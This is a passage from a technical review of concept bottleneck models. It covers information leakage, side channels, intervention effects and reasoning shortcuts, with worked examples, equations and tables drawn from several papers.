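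$L_{int}$ doesn't measure what happens when a person corrects only some of the concepts, which is how people would normally use a model with dozens or hundreds of them. Partial correction can produce a combination of scores that the label predictor has never received. If a person changes "black wings" to yes but wrongly leaves "black tail" at no, the result may match no bird in the training data. Verghese and colleagues note that this can happen even with a complete concept set.

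They first measured the problem on synthetic data with five named concepts and between 2 and 15 hidden ones. Five concepts allow 32 sets of corrections and 120 orders in which to make them, few enough to test them all. In Hybrid CBMs trained without protection, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. The harm after all five concepts were corrected grew as the task depended more on the hidden concepts, but the worst harm along the way did not.

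For the birds, they drew 80 sets of 50 concepts from the dataset's 312 and trained three Hybrid CBMs on each set. Testing all $2^{50}$ combinations was impossible, so they sampled 512 orders of correction. On average, the final loss was 0.0198 higher than before correction without $L_{int}$ and 0.0019 lower with it. But even with $L_{int}$, 91.2% of the sampled orders still passed through a harmful state.

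Their remedy is a second loss, which penalises any single correction that makes an example worse:

$$L_{mono} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S)\big].$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the task loss on an example after correcting the concepts in the set $S$. During training, $S$ and the next concept $i$ are sampled at random. Adding this loss to $L_{int}$ reduced the share of harmful orders from 91.2% to 51.4%. Task accuracy stayed at about 78% for all three kinds of model.

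The 91.2% figure overstates the harm, because an order counts as harmful if the average loss rises above its starting level at any point, even slightly. The worst increase averaged 0.0054 with $L_{int}$ alone, about a quarter of the final harm in unprotected models, and 0.0004 with both losses. But these figures are averages over many photographs. A radiologist correcting one X-ray needs to know whether the correction will help with that patient, and a model whose average loss never rises can still get individual cases wrong after a true correction.

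The experiment also weakens the claim that $L_{int}$ does not reduce concept accuracy. The mean squared error of the concept scores rose from 0.141 without $L_{int}$ to 0.156 with it, and was 0.146 when Verghese and colleagues used both losses.

### Are the explanations misleading?

Many papers on leakage argue that it makes a CBM uninterpretable. If the "obstacle" score also encodes whether the obstacle is a pedestrian, a person who thinks it only shows whether there is an obstacle misunderstands why the car brakes. The misleading weights that the 2021 papers found are a measurable form of the same problem.

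Espinosa Zarlenga replies that most of these papers never define interpretability, so nobody can test the claim. The Hybrid CBM with $L_{int}$ looks at least as good as the independent model on the measures they do use, such as concept accuracy and response to corrections. To check whether the two models also use the concepts in the same way, the 2026 paper compares the weights of their linear label predictors. For each species, it lists the five inputs with the largest weights in each model and counts how many appear in both lists.

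| Models compared | Average overlap, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Two independent CBMs from different random starts | 4.45 |
| Hybrid CBM with $L_{int}$ and an independent CBM | 4.31 |
| Hybrid CBM without $L_{int}$ and an independent CBM | 2.01 |

The first two figures are not statistically different, and lists of other lengths give similar results. The Hybrid CBM had 522 inputs, 500 of them unnamed, yet its largest weights were nearly always on the concepts that the independent model also relied on. This is good evidence that $L_{int}$ changes how the label predictor uses the named concepts.

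The lists are weaker evidence about the side channel because they leave out almost all of the 500 unnamed activations, whose small contributions can add up. If five concepts each add 2 to a species' score and 500 activations each add 0.05, the concepts contribute 10 and the side channel contributes 25. The size of a weight also depends on the scale of its input. Concept scores lie between 0 and 1, but nothing fixes the scale of the unnamed activations. Multiplying one of them by 100 and dividing its weight by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged but moves that weight down the list.

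After several corrections, the Hybrid CBM is more accurate than the independent model with all 22 concepts corrected. Both models use the same named concepts, so the side channel must account for the difference.

Correcting a model's concepts and seeing its answers improve doesn't show that the named concepts determine the answer either. Testing that requires holding the concepts fixed, changing the rest of the image, and checking whether the answer stays the same. For example, a driving model might have an "obstacle" score and a side channel that distinguishes bags from pedestrians. It could respond perfectly to every correction of "obstacle" and still give different answers for two scenes that both contain an obstacle. A passenger may want the model to make that distinction, but it means the "obstacle" score alone can't explain the answer.

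The claim that leakage makes a model less interpretable can be tested if "interpretable" means that inputs with the same concept values get the same answer. By that definition, a Hybrid CBM whose side channel supplies missing task information is less interpretable by design.

Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that a user cannot fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning from its concept scores, but argues that any CBM with an incomplete concept set has this problem, leaky or not. This argument conflates explaining why a bird belongs to its species with explaining why the model gave its answer. In a non-leaky model with missing concepts, the concept scores cannot explain the species, but they can fully explain the model's answer, even when it is wrong. In the Hybrid CBM, the concept scores cannot explain the species or fully explain the answer.

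The defence's last, practical argument is that a partial explanation is still useful. If both models offer only that, Espinosa Zarlenga sees no reason to prefer the less accurate one. This is hard to dispute when the user is a birdwatcher, but the choice is different for someone who has to show that a decision did not depend on something outside the list of concepts, such as a patient's ethnicity. Neither an accurate side channel nor a proof that covers only the named scores gives that assurance.

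### Leakage poisoning

The encoder makes the most mistakes on unusual inputs, so corrections should be most valuable there. A radiologist may recognise a bone spur in an X-ray too noisy for the model to interpret. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that leaky models often make poor use of such corrections, a failure they call leakage poisoning.

They trained models on clean images and tested them on images with salt-and-pepper noise, which set up to 10% of the colour values to their minimum or maximum. They then corrected randomly chosen groups of concepts. The clearest comparison involves post-hoc CBMs, which people build from an already trained network. The residual version adds a side channel from the network's features to the answer. These are the results for the birds with all 112 concepts:

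| Post-hoc CBM | Corrections | Clean images | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without side channel | none | 69.0% | 3.8% |
| Without side channel | all concepts | 83.5% | 83.8% |
| With side channel | none | 71.8% | 4.3% |
| With side channel | all concepts | 88.1% | 50.3% |

Noise in the images sharply reduced both models' accuracy. Correcting every concept returned the model without a side channel to its accuracy on clean images, but the model with one remained 38 points below. Recovery without a side channel is almost mathematically guaranteed, because once a person has supplied every concept score, the label predictor receives nothing from the image. With a side channel, it still receives features computed from the noise. The 112 concepts already identify the species, so the side channel reduced accuracy in this test without supplying any missing information.

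CEMs have the same weakness, since both of their vectors come from the image. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues corrected every concept and plotted the vectors in two dimensions, and those from clean and noisy images still formed separate groups.

They propose a minimum standard for such cases, bounded intervenability. After a person supplies some concept values, the model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that receives those values and no image. If it is less accurate than that, predictions would be better made without the image. Among the designs that cope with incomplete concept sets, only their own, MixCEM, usually met this standard on noisy images.

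MixCEM splits each concept vector into a constant part, which is the same for every image, and a residual computed from the image. It multiplies the residual by $1 - H(\hat{c})$, where $H$ is the entropy of the concept score in bits. A score of 0.99 has an entropy of 0.08, so 92% of the residual is kept. A score of 0.5 has an entropy of 1, so none of it is kept. The design works because noisy images tend to produce uncertain scores. An extra loss trains the label predictor to do the task from the constant parts alone, using the true concept labels.

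On the animal task with a tenth of the concepts, MixCEM with every concept corrected reached 98.0% on clean images and 83.7% on noisy ones. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report improvements of up to about 48% over CEMs on the noisy images. Some of the damage persists, since noise still lowers the result by 14 points. An unusual image that still produces confident scores would also pass through the gate, and a person cannot correct a concept that the noise has made unrecognisable.

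Results were similar for blurred, shrunken and rotated images. They were less clear in a test where the background was a clue to the species in the training photographs but not in the test photographs. With a complete concept set and no corrections, standard CBMs, ProbCBMs and Hybrid CBMs all did better than MixCEM. Hybrid CBMs have an unrestricted side channel, so the amount of leakage alone cannot explain which models relied on the background.

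The 2026 defence lists leakage poisoning among the safety objections but doesn't rebut it. Espinosa Zarlenga calls worries about shortcuts legitimate, including their consequences for fairness and privacy, but sets them aside because they affect deep networks in general. That is reasonable for misleading backgrounds, which cause errors in ordinary classifiers too, but less so for leakage poisoning, where a person has supplied the right concept values and the side channel keeps the model from benefiting. $L_{int}$ doesn't directly address this problem either. It trains the label predictor on true concepts combined with residuals from the training images, so the predictor isn't trained on residuals from images unlike those.

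## Can leakage be removed, and at what cost?

A label predictor that receives only the true concept labels cannot have an expected task loss below $H(Y \mid C)$, the uncertainty about the task label that remains once the concepts are known, but a leaky model can. If the concept set is incomplete, removing leakage therefore lowers accuracy, unless the missing information reaches the label predictor by another path. If the set is complete, the concept labels contain as much information about the task label as the image does, and any lost accuracy comes from the method used to remove leakage.

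### Hard scores and independent training

The oldest remedy is to train the concept predictor and the label predictor $f$ independently and to use hard scores. Since $f$ never receives a soft score, it cannot learn to use one. Makonnen and colleagues note a drawback: the two predictors cannot adapt to each other during training.

Using hard scores alone lowered accuracy only slightly in recent tests. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* compared soft and hard models with the same kind of image encoder. The hard models were less accurate by 0.3 points on the bird photographs, 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100. They still used the task loss to train $g$, so these figures don't include any accuracy lost through independent training.

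The hard model of Havasi and colleagues averages over the possible concept values instead of using a threshold, which lets soft information back into the output. In the driving example, $f$ learns from the labels that an obstacle means a 50% chance of braking. With a threshold, the model predicts 0.5 for both the plastic bag and the pedestrian. With averaging, it predicts $0.70 \times 0.5 = 0.35$ for the bag and $0.98 \times 0.5 = 0.49$ for the pedestrian. A car that brakes whenever the prediction exceeds 0.4 would then brake for the pedestrian but not for the bag, even though $f$ received only zeros and ones. Independent training at least doesn't optimize $g$ to widen this gap.

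### Can a binary score leak?

Parisini and colleagues treat hard, independently trained models as free of leakage by construction. Mahinpei and colleagues found that random hard concepts become better at predicting whether a digit is odd or even as their number grows, and warned that leakage may be a problem whatever form the scores take. The two positions are compatible once we split the information into two parts:

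$$I(Y; C, \hat{C}) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; \hat{C} \mid C).$$

The first part comes from the true concept values. The random-concept result belongs to this part because the predictor received the true values of those concepts. Many correct bits can reveal a lot about an image without any leakage. The second part is leakage, which is zero if the hard scores are always right.

But real encoders make mistakes, and those mistakes can carry information. Suppose the driving model passes along a hard "obstacle" score for the same scenes as before (half empty roads, a quarter bags, a quarter pedestrians).

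| Mistakes in the hard score | Concept accuracy | Leakage $I(Y;\hat{C} \mid C)$ | Best task accuracy from the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 bits | 75% |
| Misses a quarter of bags and a quarter of pedestrians | 87.5% | 0 bits | 75% |
| Misses half of the bags | 87.5% | 0.16 bits | 87.5% |
| Misses every bag | 75% | 0.5 bits | 100% |

The second and third encoders make the same number of mistakes, but only the third encoder's mistakes depend on what the obstacle is. The last encoder is wrong about every bag and leaks as much as the soft score did.

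Concept accuracy does limit this kind of leakage. A hard score that is wrong in a fraction $e$ of cases can leak at most

$$h(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

bits, which is 0.08 bits when $e$ is 1%. A soft score has no such limit, since it can be on the correct side of 0.5 every time and still leak half a bit. But the limits add up. With 112 hard scores, each wrong 3% of the time, the ceiling is almost 22 bits, nearly three times what it takes to identify one of 200 species. Real mistakes overlap and depend partly on chance, so the actual amount should be far smaller.

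A predictor trained on the encoder's hard scores can learn which of the encoder's mistakes go with which task label. This probably explains the predictor's advantage in the audit by Saralajew and colleagues. Independent training prevents the predictor from learning these associations.

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of leakage. Ragkousis and Parbhoo define it as what soft scores add to the hard representation, so hard scores cannot leak and the mistakes in the table don't count as leakage. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) argues that hard models can leak through concepts that are irrelevant to the task. If those concepts have their correct values, the information belongs to the first part of the split.

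For a given encoder, hard scores cannot leak more than soft ones, because the hard score is computed from the soft score, and computing one variable from another cannot add information. The random-concept tests by Mahinpei and colleagues and the uninformative-label tests by Lockhart and colleagues are both consistent with this. A jointly trained hard model might still leak more than a separately trained soft one, but this would be due to the difference in training.

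### Predicting the concepts one after another

Hard scores can lose accuracy even with a complete concept set, because a standard encoder predicts each concept separately. Suppose every animal has either fur or scales, but never both, and one photograph is too dark to tell which. The encoder gives each concept a probability of 0.5. Sampling the two concepts separately gives "both" a quarter of the time and "neither" another quarter, and $f$ never received either combination in training. A soft model passes the two scores of 0.5 to $f$, which can learn to predict from them.

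Havasi and colleagues fix this by predicting the concepts in a fixed order, each one from the image and the concepts before it:

$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{k} p(c_k \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1}).$$

The model first draws "fur" with probability 0.5, then gives "scales" a probability of 0 if it drew fur and 1 if it didn't. It draws 200 complete sets of concepts this way and averages $f$'s predictions.

Corrections need an extra step, because a person may correct a concept that comes late in the order. The model fixes the corrected value in every sample and weights each sample by the probability that the model would have given that value. If a person confirms scales, samples with fur get a weight of 0, so the correction also changes the prediction for fur, which comes earlier in the order.

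Havasi and colleagues tested this on the birds and on hospital records, where the task is to compute a warning score from 0 to 15 using 22 concepts such as "severe fever". Both concept sets are complete. Below, "concepts right" means all of an example's concepts are right.

| Model | Hospital: concepts right | Hospital: task | Birds: concepts right | Birds: task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
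| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, one after another | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

Sequential prediction brought the hard model to within a percentage point of the best soft model on the birds and slightly above it on the hospital records. The soft model with $\lambda = 0.01$ almost never got all 112 bird concepts right but identified the species 82% of the time, a clear sign that $f$ was using something other than the concepts.

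The improvement in concept accuracy on the birds is harder to interpret. The plain hard model scores 68.0% and the soft independent model 48.1%, although both train $g$ with the same concept loss. The hard model trained for 150 passes through the data and the soft one for 60, so the training settings probably explain much of the gap. Because of majority voting, a model can also get every concept right by recognising the species, and the sequential model's two accuracies on the birds are indeed almost equal.

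Sequential prediction is slow to train. The reported total training time rose from about 8 minutes to 58 minutes on the hospital records and from 53 minutes to 4.6 hours on the bird dataset.

### Newer models of dependence

Stochastic CBMs avoid the fixed order by giving the concept logits a joint Gaussian distribution, whose covariances represent how the concepts vary together. After a correction, the model finds a plausible logit for the corrected concept and updates the other logits from that single value.

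*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, from November 2026, replaces the Gaussian with a set of $K$ unnamed classes, each a typical combination of concepts. Within a class the concepts are independent:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x) \prod_j p_{kj}(x)^{c_j}\,(1 - p_{kj}(x))^{1 - c_j}.$$

Here $\pi_k(x)$ is the probability that the image belongs to class $k$, and $p_{kj}(x)$ is the probability of concept $j$ within that class. A correction changes only the class probabilities, by Bayes' rule. Suppose an image is equally likely to belong to an "all black" class or a "mostly pale" class. A black crown and a black throat each have probability 0.9 in the first class and 0.1 in the second, so the model gives "black throat" a probability of 0.5. If a person confirms the black crown, the probability of the "all black" class rises to 0.9, and the probability of "black throat" rises to $0.9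 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$.

On the bird dataset, this model reached 72.4% accuracy without corrections, against 67.5% for the soft CBM and 67.3% for the hard one. After five corrections it reached 96.9%, compared with 87.5% for the stochastic CBM and 76.8% for the hard CBM. It also beat the soft CBM by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on CIFAR-100. In these tests, modelling dependence more than made up for the accuracy lost by using hard scores.

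The model may still leak, because it averages over concept probabilities and trains its encoder partly on the task loss, which can shift those probabilities to suit the task. The paper's evidence against leakage is the shuffled-label test, which can miss leakage that arises only when the labels are meaningful. A second problem is that the learned dependencies between concepts describe typical images. For an unusual bird with a black crown and a white throat, confirming the crown pushes the throat score in the wrong direction.

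### A side channel that can be switched off

None of this supplies information that the concepts lack. For incomplete sets, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of unnamed binary variables $z$, 20 for the hospital records and 100 for the birds. They train it with

$$\log p(c \mid x) + \log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}\big[p(y \mid c, z)\big].$$

The first term trains the named concepts. The second trains the label predictor on the true concept labels and on side-channel values computed from the image, so the side channel improves the objective only by adding information the concept labels don't contain. Espinosa Zarlenga's later loss for benign leakage uses the same combination.

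The side channel can be switched off when a user wants an answer based on the named concepts alone. A small extra network learns which values of $z$ usually accompany each set of concept values, and the model then draws $z$ from this network instead of computing it from the image. In the driving example, $z$ might be a single bit for "pedestrian". When the side channel is on, the model computes this bit from the image and brakes only for pedestrians. Switching it off makes the bit 1 for half of all obstacles, regardless of whether they are pedestrians, so the prediction returns to a 50% chance of braking.

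Comparing the two modes also gives an estimate of how complete the concept set is. On the bird data, the estimate reached 1 before task accuracy with true concept labels peaked. Some labels describe features that the photograph doesn't show, such as the colour of a hidden belly, so they help only when a person supplies them.

In tests with only some of the concepts, the model with its side channel on matched the accuracy of a soft joint CBM, and with the channel off it matched a hard CBM. Havasi and colleagues conclude that the side channel holds exactly the information that the soft model leaks. Equal accuracy doesn't establish that, because two models can be equally accurate for different reasons. The side channel's hundred bits could also encode the species itself, and the training objective doesn't penalise the channel for repeating what the concepts already provide. Corrections to the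 concepts are better evidence that the label predictor still used them. On the hospital records, corrections worked as well as in a model trained on all the concepts. On the birds, they worked nearly as well after the first one or two groups of corrections.

When the side channel is on, the answer again depends on unnamed information. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) count an unrestricted path like this as a separate source of leakage, and noise in an image can affect the answer through it even after a person has corrected every concept. Switching the channel off removes both problems, along with the extra accuracy.

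### Penalising excess information

Thresholds discard information after the encoder has computed it. Almudévar and colleagues instead train the encoder not to put it there. Their model maximises

$$\log q(y \mid z) + \beta \sum_j \log q(c_j \mid z_j) - \gamma \sum_j D_{KL}\big(p(z_j \mid x)\,\|\,q(z_j \mid c_j)\big),$$

summed over the training examples. Here $z_j$ is the score for concept $j$, which the encoder computes from the image before adding random noise. The first term rewards correct task predictions and the second rewards scores from which the concept can be recovered, as in an ordinary joint CBM.

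The new third term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Here, they are the distribution of the score given the image and a distribution that depends only on the concept label. If they are the same, knowing the image does not help predict the score once the label is known. The average divergence is an upper bound on $I(Z_j; X \mid C_j)$, the excess information in the score, so reducing it lowers the maximum possible excess.

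With Gaussian noise, the penalty becomes half the squared distance between the score and a target, which is 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". The bag's probability of 0.70 corresponds to a logit of 0.85, and the pedestrian's 0.98 to a logit of 3.89. Their penalties are 2.32 and 0.40, which pull both scores towards 3. The concept loss would not stop the pedestrian's logit from rising to 10, but the penalty there would be 24.5. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 and hides the small differences that remain. Someone correcting a concept can also enter the target value, whereas in a standard model with logits they must choose a value ad hoc.

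To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues withheld the labels for some attributes that the task depends on. In the 3dshapes images, for example, the task is to name an object's shape, and the model gets no labels for the floor and wall colours. They then measured the share of uncertainty about these hidden attributes that the scores removed beyond what the concept labels removed. "Low" and "high" below refer to the penalty weight $\gamma$.

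| Dataset | Hidden information: CBM | Low | High | Task accuracy: CBM | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (rendered objects) | 28.1% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 92.7% | 24.9% |
| 3dshapes | 18.1% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 18.0% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 88.7% |

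On the two synthetic datasets, a strong penalty removed all the measured leakage but also most of the accuracy. Models that predict from hard concepts scored about the same, 24% on MPI3D and 30% on 3dshapes, which suggests that this is roughly the accuracy the concepts alone can support. Nearly all of the ordinary CBM's accuracy above that level came from leakage.

The 3dshapes row also shows a weakness in the measure. With a low penalty, the scores revealed only 2.5% of the hidden attributes but still gave perfect task accuracy, so they must have held much information about the shape. The measure covers floor and wall colours, so it can miss an encoder that leaks the answer without leaking the colours that help determine it.

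The penalty had much less effect on photographs. On CIFAR-10, even the highest weight removed only about a twentieth of the hidden information. On the birds it removed over a third, but the scores held little hidden information to begin with, and the results varied by about a point between runs. Almudévar and colleagues suggest that the encoder's capacity limits the method on more varied images. The penalty weights may also matter, since the largest used on the photographs was 0.5. A leaked bit can lower the task loss by at most one bit and raises the penalty by at least $\gamma$ bits, so in the ideal case leakage stops reducing the total loss once $\gamma$ exceeds 1. On the synthetic images, accuracy collapsed between weights of 1 and 3.

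Information that is useless for the task was easier to remove. In 3dshapes, the viewing angle is irrelevant to the shape, yet the ordinary CBM's scores held 20.6% of the information about it. Even the lowest penalty reduced this to zero, because keeping the information would not have lowered the task loss.

Concept accuracy barely dropped; on the birds, it went from 96.3% to 95.8% at the highest weight. On CIFAR-10 and the birds, corrections also reduced errors more in the models with low and medium penalties than in the hard models. On the animals, where all the models leaked little, the methods performed almost identically.

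### Fewer concepts for each decision

CBMs built on a pretrained model such as CLIP have no human labels to train against, and enough projections of an embedding preserve nearly all its information. Wang and Paschke therefore limit how many concepts each decision can use. They arrange the classes in a tree and give each branching point its own small set of concepts. The probability of "cat" is the product of the probabilities along its path, for example "animal" at the first branch and "cat" at the second. A concept such as "side doors" can help separate animals from vehicles but is not used to separate cats from dogs.

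They report that the tree matches the accuracy of a flat model with the same number of concepts, uses fewer concepts per prediction, and gains less from random phrases. But the scores are unchanged, and each still mixes many properties of the image. A single direction in the embedding may be enough to separate two groups, and a few unrelated concepts can sometimes approximate that direction.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a related flaw in many of these models, which use one matrix to map the embedding to the concepts and another to map the concepts to the answer. The product of two matrices is a single matrix, so the whole model is a linear classifier on the embedding. Such models exceeded 85% accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet even when the concepts were random strings like "hboxpfschan".

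Tapli and colleagues add a non-linear layer to the concept encoder, which stops the two matrices from merging. This is not enough to prevent leakage, because the encoders in the 2021 experiments were already non-linear and still leaked. To recover accuracy, they also train the label predictor to imitate a classifier that receives the full embedding, which rewards the predictor for using any extra information in the scores.

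### Adding the missing concept

When the concept set is incomplete, each of these remedies either loses the accuracy that came from leakage or moves the leaked information elsewhere. Almudévar and colleagues suggest combining their penalty with one extra, unnamed variable to carry the remaining information the task needs. Mahinpei and colleagues tried such a variable in 2021 and the named scores were still impure, but their model did not penalise impurity. Adding the penalty might keep the named scores clean, though the answer would still depend partly on a variable nobody can interpret.

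Adding the missing concepts avoids both drawbacks. Mahinpei and colleagues propose using leakage as a diagnostic. If soft scores predict the task much better than hard ones, the concepts probably need revising, and an expert can try to split them into more useful ones. Havasi and colleagues likewise suggest inspecting the side channel for variables that a person can name. For the driving model, the missing concept is "pedestrian", but to add it, someone has to notice that drivers treat bags and pedestrians differently and then relabel every training image.

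## If nothing leaks, does the variable mean what its name says?

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) warned AI researchers against "wishful mnemonics", names that credit part of a program with an ability nobody has shown it to have. Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful Mnemonics* lists UNDERSTAND, GOAL, BELIEVE and KNOW as examples. "Obstacle" can be a name of this kind. Whoever wrote the concept list chose it, and training an ordinary CBM would produce the same network if the variable were called "variable 17" instead.

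A score can fail to mean what its name says in two ways. It can leak, carrying information beyond its concept, or it can have the wrong grounding, tracking something other than its concept. A "pedestrian" score of 0.9 for adults and 0.7 for children leaks but still tracks pedestrians. A "pedestrian" score of exactly 1 at every red light and 0 everywhere else has the wrong grounding because it tracks red lights.

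Leakage measures can completely miss a variable that tracks the wrong concept. Suppose that pedestrians and red lights each appear independently in half of all scenes, and that a car should stop for either. A model's hard scores detect both perfectly, but the score named "pedestrian" tracks red lights and the score named "red light" tracks pedestrians. Together, the scores contain the same information as the two labels, so $I(Y;\hat{C} \mid C)$ is zero. The CTL is zero because both concepts are equally informative about stopping, and the ICL is zero because the scores are as independent of each other as the labels are. The fault shows up only when each score is compared with the label of the same name, which it matches half the time. That comparison needs concept labels, which many models don't use.

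### Right action, wrong concept

Neuro-symbolic predictors combine a learned concept encoder with a label predictor made of fixed logical rules. Developers usually train them on task labels alone, because concept labels are expensive. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews a failure called a reasoning shortcut, in which such a model gets the task labels right by assigning the wrong meanings to its concepts.

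The main example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may go otherwise. One faulty encoder swaps the two concepts. Another merges them by setting "red light" to 1 when either is present and leaving "pedestrian" at 0. Both always lead to the right action, because the rule only checks whether at least one score is 1.

Suppose an ambulance uses the same encoder with a new emergency rule that lets it pass red lights but not drive at pedestrians. The last three columns show what the ambulance does in an emergency with each encoder.

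| Pedestrian | Red light | Ordinary rule, any encoder | Emergency, correct | Emergency, swapped | Emergency, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | go | go | go | go |
| no | yes | stop | go | stop | go |
| yes | no | stop | stop | go | go |
| yes | yes | stop | stop | stop | go |

With either faulty encoder, the ambulance drives towards a pedestrian when there is no red light. With the merged encoder, it also does so at red lights, and with the swapped one, it also stops at red lights when nobody is crossing. Both models' explanations were wrong even before the rule changed, since they would have given a red light as the reason for stopping for a lone pedestrian. A verification tool that takes its definition of "pedestrian" from such an encoder would check the wrong property.

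There are many shortcuts besides these two. An encoder keeps every action right as long as it maps the first row of the table to itself and each of the other three rows to any of those three. That allows $3^3 = 27$ assignments, one correct and 26 shortcuts. Training on more scenes cannot rule out any of the 26, because the table already contains all four combinations.

Marconato and colleagues add that shortcuts matter when someone reuses the concepts under another rule or relies on them as an explanation, but not when someone only wants accurate answers that obey the current rule.

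### Four things that decide whether shortcuts exist

Marconato and colleagues identify four factors: the rule, the combinations of concepts in the training data, the training objective, and the encoders the architecture can represent.

A rule leaves room for shortcuts when different concept values lead to the same answer. "Pedestrian or red light" gives the same label to three of the four combinations of two yes/no concepts. If the task label were $2c_1 + c_2$ instead, each combination would have its own label, and a model would need the right concepts to get the labels right. Extra constraints can help, but only if the training data include scenes where the shortcut violates them. Suppose the model also has a "green light" concept, and a new rule forbids red and green from being on together. The swapped encoder then breaks that rule whenever a pedestrian crosses in front of a green light.

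The effect of the training data is easiest to see with handwritten digits. Suppose a model learns to add digits from two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 3 as a 1 and the 2 as a 4, and both sums would still be right. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading, because 5 + 5 = 10 determines the 5, and the other sums then determine the 3, the 4 and the 2.

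The training objective can exclude some shortcuts if it rewards more than correct answers. One option is to also train the model to reconstruct the image from its concepts. This penalises the merged encoder, because its scores don't distinguish a pedestrian from a red light. The swapped encoder still passes, since its scores contain all the information needed to reconstruct the image.

Architecture can remove all 26 shortcuts in the driving example. Suppose the "pedestrian" score can depend only on whether there is a pedestrian, and the "red light" score only on whether there is a red light. The first row of the table then forces both scores to be 0 when their objects are absent, and the two middle rows force each score to be 1 when its object is present. But building such a model requires finding the pedestrians and traffic lights in the image first. Either people must draw boxes around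 them or another network must detect them, which means that much of the grounding has to come from elsewhere.

Without concept labels, developers can look for shortcuts by training several models and comparing their concepts. If a task has no shortcuts, all models that fit it perfectly must agree, so disagreement suggests that shortcuts exist. Agreement is weaker evidence that there are none, because models that start from the same pretrained network could share a wrong grounding, just as Cunningham's bird models shared much of their leaked information.

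### When the label predictor is learned too

A CBM learns its label predictor from data, which gives it more ways to be wrong, because the encoder can give the variables any meanings as long as the label predictor adapts. For the car, 208 wrong pairs of encoder and label predictor give the right action in every scene, compared with 26 wrong encoders under the fixed rule. The 208 exclude 8 pairs that differ from the truth only in the order of the concepts or in exchanging "yes" and "no".

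Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, call these wrong pairs joint reasoning shortcuts. They prove that training on task labels recovers both the concepts and the label predictor under five conditions:

- The input determines the value of every true concept.
- The true concept values determine the task label.
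- No wrong pair of a deterministic encoder and a deterministic label predictor gives the right label for every concept combination in the training data.
- Dividing probability between two concept combinations that lead to different answers never makes the label predictor more confident than the more decisive of the two would.
- The model fits the task labels as well as any model could.

The first condition fails when a photograph hides the bird's tail, and the second fails whenever the concept set is incomplete. The third is hard to check because counting the wrong pairs requires knowing the true concepts and the true rule.

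"Recovers" also has a limited meaning here. The encoder and label predictor only have to satisfy

$$g(x) = \psi(P(c)), \qquad f = f^* \circ P^{-1} \circ \psi^{-1},$$

where $c$ is the vector of true concept values, $f^*$ is the true rule, $P$ changes the order of the concepts and $\psi$ renames each concept's values one-to-one. The label predictor undoes both changes before it applies the rule. By this definition the swapped encoder is not at fault, because the concepts have no names during training. Someone has to attach the names afterwards by comparing the scores with labelled examples. A few examples should be enough if the five conditions hold, but the theorem cannot supply the names.

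Bortolotti and colleagues tested DeepProbLog and a CBM in settings with and without shortcuts, giving neither model concept labels. DeepProbLog, a neuro-symbolic system, received the correct rule, while the CBM had to learn its rule. Before scoring, the researchers matched the learned concepts to the true ones as well as possible, so that a change of order did not count as an error. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for perfect predictions.

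| Task | Model | Task labels | Concepts | Label predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | CBM | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Is the sum odd? | CBM | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Is the sum odd? | DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.43 | given |
| Classify scenes of 2–4 objects | CBM | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Classify scenes of 2–4 objects | DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.25 | given |

The first task has no shortcuts, and the CBM recovered both parts almost perfectly. In the second task, a model only needs to classify each digit as odd or even, so it can merge most of the ten digits. DeepProbLog's concept scores show that the correct rule did not prevent this.

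Several known remedies failed on the odd-sum task. Reconstructing the input, spreading predictions more evenly over the possible concept values, and contrastive learning did not improve the concepts or the label predictor. Contrastive learning, which trains a model to give altered copies of an image the same concepts and different images different ones, did reduce merging. Combining all three was no better. Training the label predictor on true concept values didn't help much either, but concept labels improved every measure.

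But concept labels don't necessarily correct the label predictor. In another test, Bortolotti and colleagues trained the CBM without any pairs that had an even first digit and an odd second digit, then tested it on those pairs alone. The task F1 was 0.01 without extra supervision, 0.40 with labels for all the concepts, and 0.97 when the label predictor also trained on true concept values.

One shortcut that would explain the failure is to encode each digit as 1 if odd and 0 if even, then subtract the second from the first. This correctly gives 1 for odd–even pairs and 0 for pairs of the same kind. The missing even–odd pairs give −1, a value that never occurred in training.

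### Correct labels from the wrong part of the image

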